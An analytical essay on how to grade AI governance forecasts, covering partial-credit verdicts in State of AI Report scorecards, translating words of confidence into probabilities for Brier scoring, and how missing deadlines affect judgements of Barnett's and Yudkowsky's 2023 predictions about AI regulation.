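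| Regulators are milder because lawmakers think they overreached | Undecidable, because other pressures pushed the same way |

A forecast that is true on one reading and false on another isn't half true, so a partial isn't a sensible compromise between these verdicts. The verdict is also hard to fit to the authors' definition, since they didn't say which specific condition had failed. A reader can't tell whether they thought the implementation wasn't soft enough or was soft for the wrong reason.

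### "Limited progress" on global governance

A vague forecast can still be graded if most reasonable readings of it lead to the same grade. In *State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues predicted in October 2023 that there would be "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". They graded this a hit because the commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul remained voluntary and high-level.

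A critic could point to progress elsewhere. The G7 countries published guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, 18 days after the forecast (Webb, 2024, *Update on AI Regulation*). A code of conduct is more detailed than a summit declaration, but this one was also voluntary. In the same period, the EU passed its AI Act, which is binding but not global. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, which are more than commitments on paper, but each belongs to a single government. The best counterexample is probably the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is legally binding on countries that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed, but it had not entered into force when the authors graded the forecast a month later.

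The hit is still reasonable, because most people would call an unratified treaty and a voluntary code "limited progress". But "limited" makes the forecast very hard to refute, because the forecast did not specify how much progress would have been too much. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* later described the outcome as "no binding global enforcement regime". That is a much safer claim than the original, because the treaty does not contradict it.

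### An executive order and a court ruling

In October 2025 the authors predicted that President Trump would issue "an executive order to ban state AI legislation that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS". This could mean that the US Supreme Court would strike down either the order or the state laws, but both readings require a ruling. Trump issued an order in December. Patel explains in *AI Governance in 2025* that the order laid out plans to challenge state AI laws through litigation and funding restrictions, which is not the same as banning them. When the authors graded the forecast, they had found no matching Supreme Court ruling, and they gave it partial credit.

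This forecast is a conjunction, a claim that several things will all happen. A conjunction is true only if every part is true, so without a ruling this one was false. The rule follows from how probabilities combine. Suppose there was a 60% chance of an order and, given an order, a 5% chance that the Court would strike it down within the year. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. If the order alone gets half credit, the forecaster's expected score is 0.03 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.315 of a hit. Half credit therefore gives a claim with a 3% chance of being true about the same expected score as a plain claim with a 31.5% chance.

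Graders have a good reason to give some credit anyway. Someone who had predicted only the order would have scored a hit, so under a strict rule the authors lose credit for adding detail. They also get the same score as someone who predicted that Trump would leave state AI laws alone, even though the authors understood the situation better.

Splitting the forecast into parts keeps this information without calling a false claim half true. The forecast was right that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws, which was probably the easiest part. It was wrong that the order would ban them, on the ordinary meaning of "ban", and wrong as of the grading date that the Court would strike something down. Splitting doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forecaster can pad a bold claim with safe ones and collect a hit for each, but it does let readers see which part earned the credit. A summary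 can hide this as easily as a verdict can. For example, Air Street Press shortened the forecast to "Trump bans state AI laws", which leaves out the ruling, the least likely part.

The authors have not graded conjunctions consistently. In 2019 they predicted that AI governance would become a bigger topic and that at least one major AI company would substantially change its governance model. They graded this a miss, with the comment "Nope, business as usual", although the first half was very likely to come true. In 2025 they predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council in September 2026, and the authors graded this forecast a partial, although they could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate.

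State of AI Report also predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 midterm or gubernatorial elections. By October 2026, data centres had become a campaign issue and their critics had won primaries, but the elections were not until November. The report graded this forecast partial too, although nobody could yet know whether the opposition would sway any elections. It would have been better to leave the forecast open for another month. The report nevertheless lists it among its correct predictions, with a note that the published grade was partial.

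A prediction that something will happen for a particular reason is also a conjunction, and it causes similar trouble. One 2025 forecast was that a major lab would return to releasing frontier models openly "to win over the current US administration". The authors counted it as a hit after several companies released or promised open models, but they cited no evidence that the companies did so to please the administration. Another forecast was that "AI neutrality" would become a foreign policy doctrine because some countries couldn't build their own AI. They counted this as a miss, partly because no country had adopted such a doctrine for that reason. The two verdicts are from the same year but treat the predicted motive inconsistently.

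### "Not yet"

The clearest inconsistency is between two of the 2023 forecasts. The first was that a generative AI media company would come under investigation for misuse during the 2024 US election. The second was that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model.

| Forecast | Reason for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation over election misuse | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial |
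| Training run costing over $1 billion | "Not quite yet", with a suggestion to allow another year | Miss |

Neither event had happened when Benaich and Chalmers gave the two forecasts different grades on 10 October 2024. The election was still almost four weeks away, so the first forecast had not run out of time on its own terms, whereas the second had only the usual twelve months. That is a reason to postpone the first verdict, but it doesn't explain why a forecast should get half credit for something that hasn't happened. The election has passed, but two years later the scorecard still lists a partial, with the explanation that there is time left. Benaich and Chalmers promise never to revise a verdict quietly. That is a good rule for final verdicts, but it works badly for provisional ones that nobody returns to.

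The published half-credit success rate for 2023 is 60%. It would have been 55% if both forecasts had been scored as misses and 65% if both had been scored as partials. With only ten forecasts a year, changing one verdict from a miss to a partial adds five points.

### From "acquires" to "acquires or builds"

Another 2023 forecast concerned chips for running AI models after training. In the scorecard's version, a large AI company "acquires or builds an inference-focused AI chip company", but a note explains that the authors broadened the wording in their 2024 slides. In the original slides, Benaich and colleagues (2023) wrote only that such a company "acquires" one, and Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023) listed the forecast's topic as "Chip acquisitions".

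The prediction counted as correct only because of the two extra words. Benaich and Chalmers cited reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was raising huge sums for chips, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build" their own. None of this is an acquisition, and it is not very good evidence for the broader wording either, since raising money for a chip company isn't the same as building one and the other four companies were continuing work they had already started.

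In at least this case, State of AI Report therefore broke its rule that nobody edits a forecast after publication. It deserves some recognition for disclosing the change on the scorecard, because otherwise a reader would have had to compare slides from two different years to find it. With the original wording, the 2023 forecasts would have 4 hits, 2 partials and 4 misses, and their half-credit rate would fall from 60% to 50%.

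Some other forecasts scored as hits also missed a stated condition. In 2021 the authors predicted that a new type of small image-recognition model would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The model they cited as evidence reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both targets, and under their own rules a forecast that approaches a threshold but doesn't cross it is a partial.

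The authors have also scored themselves harshly, so these examples don't prove that they are generally too lenient. In 2022 they predicted that an elected politician would back a proposal to regulate AI labs like biosafety labs. Calls for regulation grew but nobody backed that approach, so they recorded a miss, although "directionally right but failed a specific condition" would describe the result well. In the discussion collected in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called their score of 5 out of 10 for the 2024 forecasts harsh and thought that 7 or 8 would have been defensible. Those forecasts had 5 hits and 2 partials, so counting the partials in full gives 7 without changing any verdict.

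### What a partial is worth

If a scorecard has H hits and P partials among N forecasts, and each partial counts for a fraction w of a hit, the success rate is (H + wP)/N. The choice of w matters more as partials become more common.

| Forecasts made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count for nothing | Partials count half | Partials count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
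| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 forecasts were the authors' worst yet if partial verdicts count for nothing, but better than their earlier average if partials count in full. Including the 2025 forecasts lowered the overall success rate by about five points under the first rule and raised it slightly under the second. Half of the 2025 verdicts were partials, compared with about one in seven before, so the 2025 result depends mostly on how partials are scored.

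The weight given to partials can also change which subject the authors seem to understand best. State of AI Report breaks down the 2018–2024 forecasts by topic. Policy scores higher than research (67% to 63%) if partials get half credit, but lower (50% to 56%) if they get none. There are only six policy forecasts, and the two partials among them are about the EU AI Act and the election investigation. A claim that the authors predict policy better than research would therefore depend on two of their most doubtful verdicts.

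Regrading individual forecasts changes the score less than changing the credit given to partials. Suppose a stricter grader counted the chip forecast, the executive order and the election investigation as misses, and the image-recognition forecast as a partial. The record would become 31 hits, 12 partials and 26 misses, and the half-credit rate would fall from 57% to 54%. Moving from no credit to full credit for partials changes the original record's score by 19 percentage points. No value of w is correct in general, because it gives the same credit to partials that differ greatly. The executive order forecast had a true part and a false part, the data-centre forecast had a part that nobody could judge yet, and the EU forecast had no agreed meaning.

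A separate category for partials is still better than forcing every forecast to be a hit or a miss. Benaich (2023), in the web version of *State of AI Report 2023*, argues that it stops graders from improving a record by counting an event close to the predicted one as a complete success. This is right, but it is a reason to report the partials separately. If a grader adds them to the hits at half credit, these near matches still improve the record, though by half as much.

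Half credit causes another problem when forecasts have probabilities. If a partial counts as an outcome of 0.5 in the Brier score, a forecaster who said 50% gets (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0, which is a perfect score, while one who said 80% gets 0.09. Someone who said 50% for all 69 forecasts would average about 0.20 instead of the usual 0.25, without knowing anything about AI. A fairer method is to score a partial once as true and once as false, then average the two scores. The 50% forecast then gets 0.25, and the 80% forecast gets (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34.

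### The case for broad words

The best argument for vague words like "softer" is that they express what the forecaster believes, while a precise substitute often does not, so using them isn't always an attempt to escape judgement. The EU could be softer on AI companies by postponing deadlines, writing lenient guidance, imposing tiny fines or making little effort to find violations. A forecaster who expects one of these but doesn't know which would misrepresent her view if she predicted a postponement specifically.

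Anyone could check Iannopollo's forecast of a first fine, but the result would be weak evidence of how strict the EU was. Regulators might fine one company to make a point and ignore the rest, or they might be so strict that every company obeys and nobody needs fining. Muehlhauser's colleagues had the same difficulty with the outcomes that mattered most to their grants.

Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. One of the 2025 forecasts was that a major retailer would report that purchases by AI agents made up more than 5% of its online sales, as advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. The authors counted it as a miss because they could not establish that either threshold had been reached.

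The argument for broad words has some merit, but it assumes that other people can tell what the forecaster meant. One way to test this is to give several graders the same forecast. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three AI chatbots to grade a prediction that Amazon's home assistant would become the "default for many". ChatGPT gave it 4 out of 10, Claude 3 and Gemini 7. This is only one forecast, and human graders who didn't know the author would be a better test, but the disagreement is not surprising when nobody has said how many people count as "many".

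Another test is whether the word had a definite meaning for the forecaster before the outcome was known. "Limited progress" passes at least in extreme cases, because everyone would agree that a world AI regulator with its own inspectors would have refuted it. "Softer than anticipated" does worse. If Benaich and Chalmers had a definite idea in 2024 of what softer implementation would be, it can't have been phased enforcement, which they already expected. Yet phased enforcement was half the reason for the verdict, so the broad word let the grader choose a meaning a year later instead of preserving what they meant.

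Broad wording can also make a forecast look more obvious than it is. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an outside review, called the 2025 forecasts mostly "matters of course", but only two of the ten became full hits. The reviewer was probably thinking of the general trends, such as growing opposition to data centres, but the forecasts also included specific conditions. Without those conditions, there would have been more hits, but the forecasts would have been less informative.

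A forecaster with a broad prediction can state it and list a few events that would count for or against it. In October 2024, someone who expected a softer EU could have listed a postponed deadline, a weakening amendment and a year without fines as evidence for her view. A year later, she would have had to admit that no deadline had been postponed, but readers would have known what she meant by "softer" and could have judged her prediction by that meaning.

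## Turning words of confidence into probabilities

Even when everyone agrees on what a forecaster predicted, a scorer needs her probability to calculate a Brier score. Forecasters writing about AI governance usually express their confidence in words like "likely" and "probably", if at all, and readers take the same word to mean very different probabilities.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed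 on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on anything in its first five months of estimates.

The attack never came, so the estimate gets a Brier score of 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. To prevent such ambiguity, Kent and a colleague drew up a chart in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision. They also made the practical objection that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose her words. Kent accepted this second objection, and he gave up on getting the chart printed in every estimate.

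Readers agree much more on the meaning of some phrases than others. In a CIA survey, the most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, but only about half of each group came within ten points of a common answer. Analysts agreed much more on "likely", with 83% of them within ten points of their most common answer, 70%. Ruth Beyth-Marom found more disagreement in a later study, from 1983, in which people's readings of "likely" ran from 30% to 80% (cited in Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012, *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*). The two results are compatible, because the range includes the most unusual readers and the survey figure describes the majority. A scorer who reads "likely" as 70% will be close to what most analysts would say, but "serious possibility" has no standard reading.

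### Separating the readers from the outcome raters

Looking up a word in a chart ignores everything else in the document, including any reasons the author gives for doubt. Lehner and colleagues had people read the whole document instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Someone extracts the predicted events by a written protocol. The protocol keeps the author's wording, even when it is vague, and leaves out conditional forecasts.
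2. Several readers go through the document and give each event a probability, based on what the text conveys and not on what they believe themselves. The average is the event's imputed probability.
3. Other people, the outcome raters, research whether each event happened in the period in question. They see neither the document nor the readers' numbers.
4. The scorer compares the imputed probabilities with the outcomes, as with any other forecasts.

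In blind rating, the outcome raters see each event described in the past tense, with no sign of whether the author expected it to happen. A rater who knows the prediction may look for evidence that fits it, especially if she wrote the prediction. Forecasters also can't reliably say afterwards how confident they were. Lehner and colleagues expected that someone who had given an event a "fair chance" would remember meaning a high probability if it happened and a low one if it didn't.

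Lehner and colleagues tested, among other documents, a January 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's stability. Three readers gave 90%, 95% and 70% to the claim that Syria would provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists, and both outcome raters agreed that it had. The estimate also described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers gave this 70%, 30% and 50%, but the outcome raters disagreed about whether it had happened, so nobody could score it. The estimate also claimed that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence in Iraq. One rater answered that outside actors had been a major driver, and the other didn't know. The researchers counted the claim as false, so one person's idea of a "major driver" decided the result.

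When readers disagree, it matters whether the scorer averages their probabilities or their scores. If reader i gives probability pᵢ, the average of n readers is p̄ and the outcome is o, then

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the variance of the readers' probabilities. If one member of Kent's board chose 20% and another chose 80%, their average would be 50%, which scores 0.25, but their separate scores of 0.04 and 0.64 average 0.34. The difference of 0.09 comes entirely from their disagreement. Averaging the probabilities first, as Lehner and colleagues did, therefore gives an ambiguous forecast a better score than its readers' probabilities would receive on average. A scorer who does this should also publish each reader's probability.

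### A test on 237 events

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 14 documents about countries such as Iran, Iraq, Sudan and South Africa. Nine were forecasts by Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified US intelligence estimates. The documents contained 237 predicted events.

The readers agreed fairly well. For the 201 events to which all three main readers gave a probability, the intraclass correlation was 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the variation in their probabilities came from differences between events and the rest from differences between readers. Some of the differences between readers were systematic, since one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. On the two intelligence estimates, which three more people read, the correlation fell to 0.62.

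Establishing the outcomes was harder. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, though random guessing would have produced agreement half the time. If each rater is right with the same probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 79% then implies r ≈ 0.88, so each rater got about one event in eight wrong. Lehner and colleagues adjusted for these errors and found that the results barely changed.

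Only 187 of the 237 events could be settled, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. The other 50, about a fifth of the total, received no score. A scorer should report the number of unscored events, just as she should count the "may" claims she leaves out.

The forecasts scored poorly on accuracy but well on calibration. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the probability and the outcome, was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50%. Events that did not happen had received an average probability of 52%. On calibration, the observed frequencies differed from the imputed probabilities by an average of 11 percentage points. For example, readers put 51 events at about 90%, and 41 of them (80%) happened. Experts in Tetlock's studies, who had stated their own probabilities on precise questions, were slightly worse calibrated.

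Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference to what authors choose to write about. Short political forecasts leave out obvious events and mostly mention things the author thinks will probably happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes only the events to which she gives 75%. She is off by 0.25 three times out of four and by 0.75 otherwise, so her mean absolute error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is worse than the documents' 0.356. AI governance predictions are subject to the same selection, so their average error is a poor measure of the author's judgement unless it can be compared with other people's on the same events. Calibration is less sensitive to the selection, but measuring it requires far more predictions than most authors make.

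Hindsight may also have affected the scores. For 11 of the documents, readers assigned probabilities years after the events, so they may have read more confidence into predictions they knew had come true. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by having readers assess three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 near the start of the forecast period. The error on these was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for older Stratfor forecasts on the same regions, which suggests that hindsight had not lowered the error on the older ones. But the errors listed for the three documents are 0.625, 0.238 and 0.099, and weighting them by their 28, 8 and 16 events gives 0.40, not 0.31. If 0.40 is correct, the readers who couldn't know the outcomes did slightly worse, and the overall error rises from 0.356 to 0.38. Either way, three documents with such different results can't rule out an effect of hindsight. The similar calibration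 figures for the two groups of Stratfor forecasts are better evidence against it.

### Readers with their own opinions

Readers can also confuse what a document conveys with what they believe. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) measured this confusion while comparing two sources of forecasts within the US intelligence agencies. The first was a set of 41 sensitive reports that experts had written together, from which the study drew 99 questions. The second was an internal prediction market, where staff traded on the same questions using points instead of money.

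Seventy-one of the questions were precise and 28 were fuzzy. In an invented example of the source material, a report warns that two groups might clash and cause widespread fighting. The precise question would be whether a confrontation would kill at least 100 members of the two groups within a week, before a fixed date. The fuzzy question would be only whether "elements" of one group would "seek to confront" the other's militia. The market's administrators settled all 28 fuzzy questions at their own discretion.

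| Questions | Number | Mean error, imputed from reports | Mean error, market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 71 | 0.412 | 0.305 | 0.107 |
| Fuzzy | 28 | 0.427 | 0.300 | 0.127 |
| All | 99 | 0.416 | 0.302 | 0.114 |

The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth. Traders had newer information because each question came at least 13 days, and usually more than a month, after its report. But the market's advantage was greatest after the shortest delays, the opposite of what one would expect if newer information explained it. When the readers could also take recent events into account, their error fell only to 0.394.

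These figures depend on whether the imputed probabilities reflected the reports rather than the readers' own views. Five experienced analysts read the reports, but most questions had only two or three readers. Each reader first gave her own probability for an event, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. If readers ignored their own views, a reader's own probability and her imputed one should fall on the same side of the average imputed probability about half the time. They did so 61% of the time. Stastny and Lehner considered this a small effect and concluded that the readers had done a reasonable job.

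Mandel (2019) disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*. He calculated a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and their imputations, and argued that readers who gave their own forecast first would find it nearly impossible to put it aside. He also found that their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188), while their imputations were less accurate (0.252). On his account, Stastny and Lehner had mostly compared the market with five analysts doing an unfamiliar and difficult task.

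The correlation probably overstates the problem. Readers and report authors knew many of the same facts, so their forecasts would be correlated even if every reader were neutral. The 61% figure is less affected because it compares each reader with others who read the same report, but it doesn't measure how far she moved. Mandel is right that the study can't establish how accurate the reports were. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Stastny and Lehner themselves regarded wide disagreement as evidence that a report didn't contain a meaningful forecast.

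Readers' own opinions would probably distort their interpretation of words like "likely" more in AI governance than in other subjects, because people who follow AI governance tend to have strong opinions about it. Someone who thinks governments never act in time might read "regulation is likely" as 55%, while a former regulator might read it as 80%. A scorer can reduce the problem by recruiting readers with different views, not asking them for their own forecasts first, and dropping or flagging any prediction to which they assign widely different probabilities.

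An imputed probability measures how readers understood an author's text, even if she had a different number in mind. Kent meant 65%, but that did not help officials who had read his words as something much lower. If the outcome is still unknown, it is better to ask the author for a number.

### The Takshashila Institution's eleven predictions

Authors sometimes rate their own confidence without using numbers. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian public policy centre, published 11 predictions on 16 April 2025, each with a label of "High" or "Moderate". According to Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI Governance, 2024*, the label reflects how likely they thought the prediction was to be accurate over the coming year. In February 2026, Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, graded the predictions:

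| Prediction, shortened | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds for AI rules will lose relevance | High | Partial |
| Investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure will increase | High | Accurate |
| China and the EU will keep promoting open models | High | Accurate |
| India's subsidised computing capacity will be underused | High | Wrong |
| Governments will put innovation before accountability | Moderate | Accurate |
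| US chip restrictions on China will not escalate | High (originally Moderate) | Partial |
| US federal safety and bias rules will be scrapped or weakened | Moderate | Accurate |
| A few companies will withhold AI products from the EU | Moderate | Accurate |
| US Diffusion Framework will not stop leading Chinese models | Moderate | Partial |
| India will focus on regulating harmful content | Moderate | Accurate |
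| AI governance will become a bigger requirement within companies | Moderate | Partial |

With the labels in the 2026 scorecard, the five High predictions included 2 accurate, 2 partial and 1 wrong, and the six Moderate ones included 4 accurate and 2 partial. Suppose that High means 80% and Moderate means 60%. If partials count as true, the Brier score is

(4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.16) / 11 = 0.160

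If they count as false, it is

(2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 11 = 0.305

Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the authors look skilled under one rule and worse than useless under the other.

The chip prediction's label also changed, from Moderate in April 2025 to High in the 2026 scorecard. This was probably a copying error, because the change improves the score if partials count as true and worsens it if they count as false. The original label is the right one to use, since it records the confidence stated before the outcome was known. Using it brings the two scores slightly closer together, to 0.171 and 0.280.

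The 80% and 60% are assumptions, since the authors never gave numbers. Kent's chart suggests some alternatives. High and Moderate could mean his "almost certain" and "probable", or his "probable" and "chances about even". With the original labels, the scores are:

| High | Moderate | Partials count as true | Partials count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 75% | 0.120 | 0.334 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.171 | 0.280 |
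| 75% | 50% | 0.227 | 0.273 |

How the four partial verdicts are counted matters more here than the exact percentages assigned to the labels. If partials count as true, the score is 0.25 or better for any pair of percentages between 50% and 100%. If they count as false, it is 0.25 or worse for any such pair in which High means at least 60%. Within those limits, the percentages affect only how far the score is from 0.25.

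The labels don't seem to have been informative. If partials count as false, 2 of the 4 High predictions came true and 4 of the 7 Moderate ones did. If partials count as true, the figures are 3 of 4 and 7 of 7. Moderate predictions came true more often in both cases, but with so few predictions this could easily be chance.

Some of the predictions also contain a second expression of confidence. One, made with moderate confidence, was that EU penalties would lead a few companies to withhold products, and that this "might" lead to milder enforcement. A reader can't tell whether the moderate confidence also covers the milder enforcement. Kent noticed a similar problem with phrases such as "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives only 56%, which the writer almost certainly didn't intend. It would be fairer to score the withheld products at the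 Moderate probability and list the "might" separately.

### An order revoked before the forecast

Two of the verdicts rely on the revocation of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost three months before Reddy and colleagues published their predictions. They already knew about the revocation, because they discussed it in the same publication.

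The prediction about computing thresholds should therefore count as wrong. Goswami and colleagues called it partially accurate because the revocation had removed the US threshold, while the EU had kept its own, set at 10²⁵ operations. They noted that the EU also uses other criteria, such as a model's number of users, but these supplement the threshold and don't replace it. If the revocation is excluded, they cited no threshold that lost its force after April 2025. The prediction's wording may have contributed to the mistake, since it described the US threshold as if it were still in force.

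The prediction that federal safety and bias rules would be scrapped or weakened has better support. Goswami and colleagues listed the revocation first, but they also cited the revision of a federal risk framework to remove guidance on bias, and new guidance on "Preventing Woke AI". Both came after April. However, the Takshashila Institution's web edition of the 2026 report notes that risk-management rules for high-risk government AI systems still apply. "Accurate" is a reasonable verdict, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the scorecard. A forecaster who already knew about the revocation also had good reason to be more than moderately confident.

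Some of the other evidence is hard to date. Goswami and colleagues counted the prediction about withheld products as accurate because Apple and Meta had restricted launches in the EU, but they didn't say when the companies made those decisions. The timing is clear for the Diffusion Framework, a US plan to limit exports of AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect. A rule that never applied couldn't have stopped Chinese models, so the prediction that it wouldn't was bound to be literally true, whatever Chinese companies achieved.

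Blind rating would have caught the problem with the executive order if the scorer had specified the dates. An outcome rater would have had to judge whether computing thresholds lost their relevance between 16 April 2025 and the date of grading, and January's revocation fell outside that period. The authors instead graded their own predictions with the original wording in front of them, using a summary of how policy had changed under Trump as evidence.

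Changing the verdict on computing thresholds to wrong raises the score from 0.171 to 0.225 if the remaining partials count as true, and leaves it at 0.280 if they count as false. The average is 0.253, about the same as for always saying 50%. This one correction removes most of the apparent skill with probabilities of 80% and 60%, though 11 predictions are too few to show a lack of skill.

Goswami and colleagues also published 15 predictions for 2026, labelling nine High, five Moderate and one Low, again without numbers. The Low one is that the Federal Trade Commission will inconsistently enforce a law against non-consensual intimate images. "Low" could mean that they think this is only slightly more likely than not, perhaps 55%, or that it will probably not happen, perhaps 30%. If enforcement is inconsistent, the prediction scores 0.20 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second.

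## Missing deadlines and a political record that reversed

When a prediction has no deadline, the grader has to choose one, and in practice people use the day they are writing. A prediction that governments will regulate AI, with no date given, can never be proven wrong, because they could still do it later. A single law would refute the prediction that they never will, but that prediction can't be proven right, no matter how much time passes without one.

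The choice of day largely determines how hard the prediction was. Suppose Congress has a 15% chance of passing an AI safety law in any year in which it has not yet passed one. The chance that it passes one within t years is then 1 − 0.85ᵗ. Suppose also that a forecaster called such a law "likely" and readers took this to mean 70%.

| Deadline | Chance of a law by then | Expected Brier score of the 70% forecast |
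|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 0.43 |
| 3 years | 39% | 0.34 |
| 5 years | 56% | 0.27 |
| 10 years | 80% | 0.17 |

With a deadline of one year, the forecaster should expect to do much worse than someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25, but with a deadline of ten years she should expect to do better. A grader who chooses the deadline can therefore make the same prediction look bad or good. The yearly chance of a law passing won't really be constant, because laws tend to follow accidents and elections, but a later deadline can never make it less likely that a law has passed.

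### Barnett and Yudkowsky in 2023

Matthew Barnett published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He argued against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he found in many stories about AI disaster. He thought "by far the most likely scenario" was that society would adopt broad safety regulations as companies rolled out more powerful systems, and he expected the rules to become stricter and wider as capabilities grew. He worried more about hasty regulation than about none, and didn't predict that the rules would be good. He gave the example of a 1998 US copyright law that may have discouraged research on cryptography.

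Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been much gloomier that spring. In his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He again proposed an international ban in a TED talk that year, and said of it, "I say this not expecting that to actually happen" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

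Yudkowsky predicted only that governments would not ban large training runs, not that they would do nothing, so a summit or a reporting rule doesn't refute him. He wrote that he had "a tiny flash of hope" because he had heard that people outside the AI industry reacted to the risk more sensibly than people inside it. Both men's forecasts are right if governments adopt broad regulations but never ban large training runs. In that case, anyone who scores only one of them as right has misread at least one forecast.

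Neither forecast has a deadline. In the LessWrong comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett said his claim was about the trajectory, meaning how well society responds given the evidence and the level of AI capabilities at the time. This ties the forecast to capabilities instead of dates. If the rules are still weak in 2030, he can say that AI is not yet powerful enough to provoke strong ones, but he would have trouble defending the claim if AI became much more powerful while the rules got weaker. A critic in the comments warned that the trend might reverse.

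Barnett set a deadline for only one claim. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If the yearly chance is constant, this range implies an 8–19% chance each year and only a 21–45% chance of adoption by October 2026. Three years without such a rule are therefore weak evidence against him. A sceptic who put the yearly chance at 1% would have given about 97% to nothing happening so far, compared with the 55–79% implied by Barnett's range, so the evidence shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of less than two. Barnett also wrote a Manifold question about this claim. A question with very similar wording, probably his, stood at 82% in February 2026, as listed on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*.

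### The record at four dates

At the end of 2023, the undated part of Barnett's forecast looked accurate. Biden's order had invoked the Defense Production Act for its reporting requirement, as Reason describes. At the Bletchley summit in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that acknowledged potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. MIRI (2024) admitted in January that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. Its chief executive had attended a Senate forum that opened with a request for each participant's probability of doom. But no government had banned large training runs, and the EU had not formally adopted its act.

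US AI policy had changed direction by the end of March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day in office, as an analyst quoted by Reason had predicted. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President Vance gave a speech that a guest on a Lawfare podcast summarised as less about safety than about innovation and investment. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US Commerce Department didn't drop "safety" from its own institute's name until June, so a grader in March should not count that change.

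AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the change in the US federal stance a "total reversal" and describes a regulatory chill in the EU. The institute campaigns for stronger rules, but its description of the US is fair. The EU's position was less clear, because its AI Act had become law in August 2024 and the first bans under it began to apply in the same month as the Paris summit. A grader would have marked Barnett wrong by looking only at the US, but right by looking at the EU.

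In late 2025, US states were passing AI laws while the federal government opposed them. California's governor signed SB 53 in September. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer. It doesn't require them to test for deception, so it falls short of Barnett's dated claim. Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. A grader who stopped on 10 December would have missed both. The EU was considering delaying the high-risk duties in its AI Act.

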